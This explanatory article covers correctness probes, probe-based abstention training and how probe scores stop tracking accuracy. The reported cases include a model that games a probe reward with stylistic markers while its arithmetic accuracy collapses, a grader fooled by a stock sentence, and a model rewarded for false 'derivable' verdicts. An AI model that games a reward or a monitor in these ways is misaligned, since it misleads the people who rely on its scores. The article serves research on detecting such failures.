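# Telling real gains in a language model's self-knowledge from a correctness probe that no longer tracks accuracy

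## Correctness probes and how abstention is trained on them

A correctness probe is a small, usually linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer to a question will be right. Language models hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones, but their activations often separate right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does. Researchers first used probes to study models and monitor their output, and more recently to train models to abstain, which means giving a reply such as "I don't know" instead of an answer. In the training examples, the model abstains wherever the probe predicts an error.

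A model trained this way tends to abstain where the probe score is low. This may be because the model has become better at identifying questions it would answer incorrectly. Alternatively, the probe score may have stopped tracking accuracy, in which case matching it is no longer desirable.

### Fitting a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The layer adds to this vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last token of a question has 29 of these vectors, each with 2,048 numbers.

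In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) give about the simplest recipe for fitting a probe. They ask the model questions, let it answer with no randomness in its choice of words, and compare each answer with a trusted reference. This gives each answer a gold label, a right-or-wrong mark that is independent of the probe. They also record the activation at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer, so each question yields one vector and one label.

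The same correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Shakespeare" and "the Bard of Avon", so many researchers use a second language model to grade answers. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, gave a judge model three differently worded prompts for each answer and kept only the answers on which the three verdicts agreed. Blind human grading of 100 items matched their labels on 98%. For program code, unit tests can supply the label, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026).

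The remaining task is ordinary classification, usually done with logistic regression. It computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights (one for each number in x), b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the output is near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. This output is the probe score, and a higher score predicts that the answer is more likely to be right. The points where w·x + b equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with predicted right answers on one side and predicted errors on the other. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a simpler method. They subtract the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for right ones and score each question by its activation's position along that direction.

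In their experiments, 160 questions were enough to find a robust direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. With a small sample, a classifier can fit chance patterns because each vector contains thousands of numbers. The pipeline in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* guards against this by compressing each vector to 16 numbers before fitting and testing the probe only on questions outside the fitting set. The paper also cautions that a successful probe shows only that the activations separate the two groups, not that the model uses that direction.

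It also matters which token the probe reads. Liu and colleagues found the usable signal concentrated in the answer's own tokens, and a probe on the last token of the question has no access to those.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a model answers five questions. It gets three right, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

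The model abstains on any question whose confidence score falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers three of the five questions and gets two of those right, so its coverage (the share of questions it answers) is 60% and its accuracy when answering is 67%. If every score is halved, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.83, but all five scores fall below 0.5 and the model answers nothing. This is because AUROC measures only discrimination, meaning how well a score or an abstention decision separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, and doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

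Judging an abstention also requires the forced answer, which is the answer a model gives when it isn't allowed to abstain. The forced answer shows whether "I don't know" replaced a wrong answer or a right one.

Probes fall well short of an AUROC of 1. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, across six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which is little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues reached 0.86 on TriviaQA with the more recent Qwen3.5-9B, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe and reading the answer as well as the question. The code probe reached 0.88. At an AUROC of 0.8, a probe scores the wrong answer above the right one in a fifth of right–wrong pairs, and any training method that uses the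 probe's outputs as labels also trains on those errors.

Probe scores and abstention agree to some extent even without training for it. A few of the models in *No Answer Needed* replied "I don't know" to some questions although the prompt urged them to answer. These questions had low probe scores, lower than those of questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe's direction also captures confidence. But they labeled the "I don't know" replies as wrong when fitting the probe, which may explain part of the pattern.

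### How a probe enters training

Abstention training began without probes. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model the training questions and split them by whether its answer matched the reference answer. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples that added "I am sure" after the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A variant replaces the reference answer to the questions the model got wrong with an expression of uncertainty such as "I don't know".

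Other researchers have changed where the labels come from. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers to each question, grades them all, and teaches the model to add a "don't know" marker only where all five are wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, dropped gold labels altogether. They trained six models to say "I'm not sure" wherever the untrained model had assigned a low average probability to the words of its own answer. At roughly matched coverage, they detected no difference in hallucination between this method and a version that used gold labels. However, 36% of all test items were wrong answers that the method couldn't flag because the model had given them too high a probability.

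A correctness probe can also be used to choose training data that teaches a model when to abstain. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) did this for longer texts such as biographies. They had a model write ten texts about each subject, split the texts into single claims, and used a logistic-regression probe on a middle layer to select which claims to keep. If no claim survived, they replaced the text with a refusal. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the filtered biographies raised the share of supported claims in biographies of other people from 29.6% to 76.6%, compared with 69.5% for a filter that checked claims against Wikipedia and 53.4% for a random filter. With the probe filter, the abstention rate rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. A separate model scored the results by comparing each claim with Wikipedia, so the measured improvement does not depend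 on trusting the probe.

All these methods use the signal to produce labels for ordinary fine-tuning. Training can also optimize the probe score directly, either as a reward in reinforcement learning, as in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), or as a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### GeoDe

GeoDe ("geometric denoising") uses a probe both to choose the training questions and to label them. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that gold labels can misrepresent what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as right and a badly formatted answer counts as wrong. When they plotted the activations, known and unknown questions overlapped heavily near the probe's boundary but separated cleanly far from it, so they train only on questions far from the boundary.

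1. Put 10,000 TriviaQA training questions to the model and split them by whether its answer is right.
2. Fit a logistic-regression probe to the two groups, using the final-layer activation at the last token of the question. (A second version uses the last token of the answer.)
3. For each of the remaining training questions, about 77,600 of them, compute the distance from the boundary, |w·x + b| / ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of the vector w.
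4. Keep the 25% of questions that lie farthest away.
5. Relabel them by the sign of w·x + b. If it is positive, the reference answer stays as the training target. If it is negative, the target becomes "I don't know".
6. Fine-tune the model on the result.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ||w|| = 5. A question at x = (3, 4) has w·x + b = 20 and a distance of 4. A second, at (1, 0.75), has w·x + b = 1 and a distance of 0.2. A third, at (−1, −2), has w·x + b = −16 and a distance of 3.2. With a distance cut-off between 0.2 and 3.2, GeoDe keeps the reference answer for the first question, discards the second, and trains the model to say "I don't know" to the third.

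In step 5, the probe's predictions replace the gold labels, so nobody checks whether the model can in fact answer the questions used for fine-tuning. If the probe misclassifies a question, the model is trained to abstain on a question it can answer or to answer one it can't. Discarding questions near the probe's decision boundary makes these mistakes rarer. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6 on the tenth of the questions nearest the boundary, and its accuracy rose steadily with distance from it.

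An and colleagues compare GeoDe with the "I don't know" form of R-Tuning, on randomly selected questions, and with a baseline they call Probe-Tuning. They credit Probe-Tuning to Newman and colleagues, though it adapts the idea to short answers. It follows R-Tuning's procedure but uses labels from the probe instead of gold labels, and it has no distance filter.

The answer and abstention scores are both F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For answers, recall is the share of "known" questions (those the model got right before training) that it still answers correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are right, leaving out any it has newly learned. For abstentions, recall is the share of the other questions on which the model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer, and precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on those questions. Reliability is the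 harmonic mean of the two F1 scores. The table gives TriviaQA results, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three runs, with the probe on the last token of the question.

| Method | Llama3-8B: answers | Llama3-8B: abstentions | Llama3-8B: reliability | Qwen3-8B: answers | Qwen3-8B: abstentions | Qwen3-8B: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 77.3 | 71.6 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
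| Probe-Tuning | 78.8 | 72.8 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| GeoDe | 80.9 | 73.7 | 77.1 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 |

Replacing gold labels with probe labels brings no consistent gain by itself. Probe-Tuning beats R-Tuning by 1.3 points of reliability on Llama3-8B but loses to it by 1.7 on Qwen3-8B. The improvement comes with the distance filter. On Qwen3-8B, training on the farthest quarter of the questions scored 77.6, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% cut the score to 68.1, which An and colleagues attribute to too little training data.

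Filtering the training questions without a probe also helps, though less than GeoDe does. An and colleagues tried R-Tuning on only the questions for which ten sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. This scored 76.2 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 75.0 for plain R-Tuning, 75.6 for the answer-token version of GeoDe, and 77.6 for GeoDe itself.

All these F1 scores use gold labels for the test questions, so they are stronger evidence than agreement with the probe about whether the trained models abstain on the right questions.

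### Two models with the same agreement

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its activations. Researchers fit a frozen probe before training and apply it unchanged to the trained model. The probe may score the new activations incorrectly even though they still contain the information it needs. Drift is the change in representation that causes these errors. A refitted probe is a new probe fitted on the trained model's activations, using fresh gold labels for that model's answers. Decoupling means that the probe score, or agreement with it, no longer tracks accuracy measured on gold labels.

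In a hypothetical example, two training runs produce models A and B, which are tested on 1,000 questions that were not used to fit the probe or train the models. If forced to answer every question, each model would get 600 right and 400 wrong. Each abstains on 400 questions. Each also agrees with the probe on 95% of the 1,000 questions, abstaining when the probe's score is below the threshold and answering when it is above.

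| | Forced answer right | Forced answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A answers | 520 | 80 |
| Model A abstains | 80 | 320 |
| Model B answers | 360 | 240 |
| Model B abstains | 240 | 160 |

Model A is right on 520 of the 600 answers it gives, or 87%. Its abstentions removed 320 errors but also 80 right answers. Model B is right on 360 of 600, or 60%, which is what it would score with no abstention. Its abstentions removed 160 errors, about as many as 400 questions chosen at random would contain, since 40% of the forced answers are wrong. The abstention decisions, treated as a two-valued score with ties counting half, have an AUROC of 0.83 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

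Model B can still look like a success because its hallucination rate over all questions has dropped from 40% to 24%. It would give 400 wrong answers without abstention, and now it gives 240. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers this rate without improving any individual decision.

The two models can match the probe equally well even though the probe predicts errors much better for model A than for model B. Suppose it flags 400 questions as likely errors. At 95% agreement, the model abstains on 375 of them and answers the other 25. For model A, between 295 and 345 of the 400 flags must fall on real errors. For model B, only 135 to 185 do, so the flags are close to random picks, and B's abstentions match a score that no longer tracks accuracy. Agreement is 95% in both cases because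 the calculation uses only the model's decisions and the probe's scores, not whether the forced answers were right.

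## How a probe score and accuracy come apart

Five kinds of change during training can produce a case like model B, or one that resembles it. Some require only a new probe or threshold, while others mean the training has failed.

### Five routes and their traces

Under drift, the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may rotate. A frozen probe still uses its old w, so it separates them less well, although a new w would work. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), frozen probes decayed to near chance as training continued, but realigning the new activations with the old ones restored the probes' performance without new labels.

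A score can also rise because training strengthens something that merely correlates with correctness. Suppose the right answers in the fitting data tend to be longer. The probe then gives some weight to length, because the labels don't separate length from correctness. If training makes every answer longer, the scores rise while accuracy stays the same. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) probes the steps of medical reasoning for errors. It attributes part of its probe's AUROC of about 0.82 to surface features and to the position of the step, since later steps contain more errors. The correlate may also be the model's belief that it is correct. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that correctness labels can't distinguish a probe of this belief from a probe of correctness, because the two usually agree.

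Training may instead remove the information, and then no new probe can recover it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, for example, describes how training that makes activations resemble a probe's reconstruction of them removes whatever the probe can't reconstruct. Ordinary training often doesn't remove the information. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a probe for one type of arithmetic error had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run, while the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

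A model's behavior can also get worse without the model losing information. The models in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) made up more answers after fine-tuning, yet linear probes could still identify from their activations which questions lay outside their knowledge. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model to judge whether a statement follows from given rules, and rewarded the verdict "derivable" even without a valid proof. In runs where this reward was high enough, the model came to call most underivable statements derivable. On the simpler version of the task, a probe fitted before training could still distinguish derivable from underivable statements using the model's activations.

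Moving the threshold is a milder change. It alters how many questions the model answers, but not how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. An and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model to abstain can make it abstain too often or too rarely.

Training also changes which questions a model gets right, so labels from before training may no longer apply. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the questions it already answered most reliably. The model's rate of correct answers then rose on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong. A training example that pairs such a question with "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold an answer it is learning to give.

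Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned seven models on facts and asked them before and after whether they could answer each question. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of this self-judgment fell in six. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Further training on self-judgment after the update raised its AUROC to 0.79. Correctness labels can go out of date in both directions. In another experiment, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions in the update from 68% to 87% but lowered it on held-out questions from 67% to 55%.

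In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid old labels by testing the model as it trains. At each step of reinforcement learning, they sample several answers to a question, then penalize abstention if any answer is right and reward it if none is.

The table shows the effect each change would have on its own. Unless noted otherwise, the trained model's forced answers have fresh gold labels.

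| Change | AUROC of the frozen probe | AUROC of a refitted probe | Further trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Falls | Holds | Realigning the activations restores the frozen probe |
| Stronger correlate | Often falls, while the average score rises | May hold | Scores drop when the correlate is taken away, for instance by rewording |
| Lost information | Falls | Falls | More flexible probes fail too |
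| Moved threshold | Holds | Holds | Coverage changes |
| Different questions right | Falls on fresh labels, holds on the old ones | Holds | Forced answers differ from those before training |

In practice the changes overlap. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that frozen and refitted probes both got worse during reinforcement learning on code, with the frozen probe declining more, and cautions that the gap between them doesn't separate rotation from lost information.

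### Goodhart's law

Training that selects for a high probe score is especially likely to strengthen a correlate of correctness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1984. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give the usual wording in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

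*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple case, M = G + ξ, where the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ. For a probe, M is the score and G is how likely the answer is to be right. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then M and G have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, over all answers.

Suppose we keep only the 1% of answers with the highest M. On average, half of a high M here comes from G and half from positive error, so the expected value of G is M/2. The selected answers are better than average, but only by half as much as their scores suggest. Their scores also lie close together, while the part of G that the score can't predict varies as much as before, so the correlation between M and G within this group is only about 0.30.

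When errors are normally distributed, selecting more strongly for M still raises G, which the paper calls a very weak form of the law. If extreme errors are much more common, so that the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M, and pushing the score higher makes the answers worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error to depend on the goal. They find the same kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare, and give an example of overoptimization when extreme errors are common.

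A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why a check before training can miss the problem. A model has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's output. But a model that maximizes the reward produces only the third output, which raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers the average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

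*Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The normal-error case is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. The three-output case is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to outputs outside the range where the correlation held. Causal Goodhart involves features that accompany quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the model under training manipulates the measure.

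How far the probe score diverges from accuracy depends on how a method selects examples. GeoDe selects once, from a fixed set of questions, and within that set its probe was more accurate at the extremes. Reinforcement learning generates new answers at every step and reinforces the ones that score well, so it can produce answers that were rare or absent when the researchers fitted the probe.

### Rewarding a probe score in Countdown

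Yeung and Ramaswamy (June 2026) followed a single probe through this process in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a project report for the Stanford course CS 224R. They used Countdown, an arithmetic task in which the model gets three or four small integers and a target and must write an expression that uses each integer once and equals the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A program, the verifier, gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no readable answer.

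Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B already fine-tuned on the task and ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the verifier's mark as the reward. Accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe to the layer 16 activation at the marker that closes the model's reasoning, just before the answer. Its AUROC was about 0.98 on 406 held-out problems. A probe at the same position had reached about 0.9 before the reinforcement learning, and probes at random positions in the reasoning reached only 0.56.

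The probe worked well as long as it only ranked finished attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Withholding answers that scored below 0.86 gave 98% accuracy at about 50% coverage.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe score as the reward in two runs of 100 steps each. Run A started from the model they had trained with the verifier, and run B started from the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. The verifier still graded the answers, but its grades did not affect training.

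| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: accuracy | Run B: probe score | Run B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the probe score and accuracy stayed fairly close for about 30 steps and then diverged. In run B, where the data used to fit the probe didn't come from the starting model, they diverged almost immediately.

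The accuracy columns may understate how far accuracy fell. In a separate evaluation, the share of correct first answers fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B. The logged figures probably include the verifier's partial credit. With a credit of 0.1 for each wrong answer, run B's score would be 0.073 + 0.927 × 0.1 = 0.166, which matches its last logged value.

The report gives no AUROC for the final models, so the scores might still rank answers to some degree within a very narrow range. That would be of little use in practice. For run A's score to average 0.99 at an accuracy of 0.32, the wrong answers must average at least 0.98, so nearly all of them would pass a threshold of 0.86. The report also has no results from a refitted probe. The probe's weights stayed fixed, but each round it read activations from the latest saved version of the model, so drift in those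 activations may have raised the scores along with changes in the text.

### Style without arithmetic

Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the rise mainly to style. They compared 8,000 attempts by run B's final model with 8,000 by the model they had trained with the verifier, looking for seven kinds of marker in the reasoning, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps.

| | Trained with the verifier | Run B, final |
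|---|---|---|
| Kinds of marker per attempt | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Attempts with at least three kinds | 15% | 100% |
| Wrong attempts with at least three kinds | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation of marker count with correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In the first model, the markers carried some information about correctness, which the probe could detect. By the end of run B, every attempt, right or wrong, contained them. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

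This fits the correlate explanation well but doesn't establish it. Run B never passed through the verifier-trained model, so the columns don't show one run at two stages. The correlation would also tend to shrink for a statistical reason, because a count that varies little between attempts tends to correlate weakly with other measures. The comparison also doesn't show that the markers caused the high scores. Testing that would require rewording the attempts and scoring them again.

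In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using another kind of scorer as the reward, a separate model that grades the steps of mathematical reasoning. The average grade on new competition problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64, while accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics cut the grade to 0.47, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. When a second grading model supplied the reward, the trained model ended up producing one stock sentence that announced a step-by-step solution. The sentence contained no errors and earned a grade of 1.0, but accuracy was zero.

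In Countdown, multiplying the probe score by the verifier's mark prevented the collapse. A wrong answer can then receive at most 0.1, however high its probe score. After 100 steps from run B's starting point, the model got 61.1% of first answers right, compared with 58.3% for training on the verifier alone. The 2.8-point gain isn't significant when the analysis counts one attempt per problem (p ≈ 0.18). Another variant reached 59.8%. In it, the probe selected four of every eight attempts for the model to learn from, and the verifier still supplied the reward. The same probe did no visible harm in either variant, but both need a true verifier during training.

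### The steering test

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether the probe's direction helps produce answers. They stopped the model at the end of its reasoning, added a vector along the probe's direction to the layer-16 activation, and let the model continue. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length instead. The table gives accuracy in percent on 97 cases. Strength is the length of the added vector as a multiple of the average activation's length.

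| Strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random | After run A: probe direction | After run A: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no vector) | 57.7 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

Before the reward training, the probe direction did no better than a random one. After run A it did 8.3 points better at strength 1. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimizing the score had turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it.

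The samples are too small to support this. If the two conditions are independent samples of 97, the standard error of the difference is √(0.253 × 0.747/97 + 0.170 × 0.830/97), or about 5.8 points, so the effect is about 1.4 standard errors. (Some of the percentages fit 194 trials rather than 97, which suggests two trials per case. Treating all 194 as independent would give 2.0 standard errors.) The effect is also the largest of three comparisons, and its sign reverses at strength 2. Most of the gap comes from the random vector, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, while the probe direction raised it by 1.6.

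The claim is about a change in the probe direction's advantage. At strength 1, that advantage grew from 2.1 points to 8.3, an increase of 6.2 points with a standard error of about 9. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried a second direction, which predicts correctness but was not used as the reward, and found a difference of −1.5 points. They take this as a sign that the effect is specific to the optimized direction, but −1.5 and 8.3 are only about 1.2 standard errors apart. The effect may still be real, but detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 375 cases in each condition.

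### From Countdown to abstention

The collapse is far too large to be noise, but it comes from one small model on one task, with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and a single run from each starting point. Yeung and Ramaswamy found a similar probe AUROC, 0.974, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but didn't repeat the reward runs there. Other signals have failed in a similar way. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts, and the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell.

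The Countdown models also had to answer every problem, and they could raise the score by changing what they wrote. GeoDe fixes its labels before fine-tuning, so a model gains nothing by changing its style during training. But the labels can still reflect something that only correlates with correctness. For example, if a probe gave weight to rare names in a question, training on its labels would teach the model to abstain on questions with rare names, including those it could answer.

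A reward for surface features can even produce what looks like well-chosen abstention. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length on yes-or-no legal questions. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy when the model answered rose from 56% to 66%. But the 66% is based on about 35 answers, with a 95% interval from 49% to 79%. The missing answers were also probably due to truncation rather than caution, because the training logs show that responses grew until they reached the length limit, which cut off the line that should have held the answer.

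## Checking the trained model against held-out gold labels

In Countdown, a program could grade every answer, so Yeung and Ramaswamy could see the collapse as soon as they compared the probe's scores with the program's grades. Factual questions have no such program. The nearest equivalent is a set of questions with trusted reference answers, none of which were used to fit the probe or train the model.

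### The protocol

1. Before fitting anything, set aside the test questions. Do not use them to fit the probe, train the model, or choose a threshold or a saved version of the model.
2. Put them to the trained model and record whether it answers or abstains.
3. Where it abstains, obtain a forced answer.
4. Grade all the answers against the references. The grader should not know the probe score or whether the model abstained.
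5. Count four outcomes: answered and right, answered and wrong, abstained with a right forced answer, and abstained with a wrong one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the model as it was before training.

If the trained model agrees with the probe more than it did before training, but its abstentions are no better at separating the questions it gets right when forced to answer from those it gets wrong, then agreement with the probe no longer tracks accuracy. The gold labels can also be used to compute the probe's AUROC on the trained model.

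The counts of right and wrong answers matter both for questions the model chose to answer and for those where it abstained. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a model to search for documents and then answer from them. They rewarded it for a right answer when the documents were sufficient and for "unknown" when they weren't. Across seven test sets, the Qwen3-8B version got 53.8% right on questions it chose to answer and 10.9% on questions where it had abstained and then had to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 47.7% and 12.9%. The abstentions fell mostly on questions the model would have got wrong, but these percentages don't show how many wrong answers the model still gave.

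A rough calculation gives the missing figures for one test set, Natural Questions. Qwen3-8B got 54.1% right on the questions it answered, 11.7% on those where it abstained, and 48.4% overall with abstention switched off. If switching off abstention leaves the other answers unchanged, the model abstained on about 13% of the questions and withheld about 23% of its errors.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* needs no forced answers, because its model writes an answer before adding the "don't know" marker. The first row of the table gives the estimate for Park and colleagues, and the rows below give the shares implied by the paper's published rates.

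| Test set | All answers that are wrong | Abstentions that withhold a wrong answer | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Park and colleagues) | 52% | 88% | 23% |
| HaluEval, general questions | 70% | 92% | 56% |
| MedQA, medical exams | 82% | 91% | 51% |
| SciQ, science exams | 37% | 78% | 22% |

A model that abstained at random would have the same figure in both of the first two columns. The 91% on MedQA is therefore only about 10 points better than chance, while the 78% on SciQ is twice the chance rate. But on SciQ the model failed to abstain on more than three quarters of its errors.

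A single score can hide all this. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed claims from the training data that the base model couldn't recall consistently. On 500 biographies, the resulting model scored 76.4 for factuality, compared with 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the score counts a refusal as fully correct, and the model refused 252 times. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims it did make, up from 36.0%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues warn against taking the higher score to mean better writing at equal coverage.

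### Getting an answer from a model that abstains

The simplest method is to change the instruction. Park and colleagues left out the sentence that allowed "unknown". *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) asks the model the refused questions again, with a prompt that requires an answer.

This works better when training has tied abstention closely to the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. A model that has learned to abstain under any prompt may need a more insistent instruction to answer, and its answers may then be worse than those it would have given without abstention training.

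A small change to the prompt can have a large effect. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 78.4% of a set of logic questions correctly. When "Unknown" was added as an option, the model chose it on 42.4% of them. Since 21.6% of its original answers were wrong, at least about half of these abstentions must have replaced correct answers. On a set of science questions, it chose "Unknown" only 0.2% of the time.

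A second method is to write the opening of the reply, such as "The answer is", and let the model continue. This keeps the prompt the same but cuts out any reasoning the model would have written first. It therefore tends to understate what the model can answer, particularly on questions that take several steps.

The third method, repeated sampling, is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and grade the replies that contain an answer. The result depends on how many right answers count as knowing. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each try has a 67% chance of at least one right answer in five tries. Becker and colleagues used a stricter rule when they built their training data. They asked the base model five differently worded questions about each claim, took two answers to each, and counted the claim as known if at least two questions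 drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. Sampling also leaves nothing to grade when the model abstains every time, and those are probably the questions it is least likely to get right.

When a model refuses to answer, the easiest substitute for the answer it would have given is one from another model, usually the one before abstention training. Becker and colleagues compared their model's refusals with the answers of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same subjects. Nearly all the refusals concerned subjects on which the other model hallucinated, though some concerned well-known subjects. This is good evidence that their model refuses on hard subjects, but it doesn't show what that model would have written had it answered.

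One way to measure a forcing method's bias is to apply it to every question, including those the model answers without being forced. Bamboogle, the smallest test set Park and colleagues used, has 125 questions. Their percentages for Qwen3-8B correspond to 60 right answers out of 107 where it answered and 1 out of 18 where it abstained, a total of 61. With abstention switched off for every question, it got 62 right. Changing the prompt barely affected the total, although gains and losses on individual questions may have canceled out.

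### How abstention training changes the answers

Training a model to abstain can also make it better or worse at answering. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by following each question from before training to after it:

errors after = errors before − (answers corrected − answers broken) − errors withheld

They applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, training corrected more answers than it broke, by an average of 5.1% of the questions answered, with a range of 1.2% to 9.1%. Part of the fall in the error rate therefore came from better answers.

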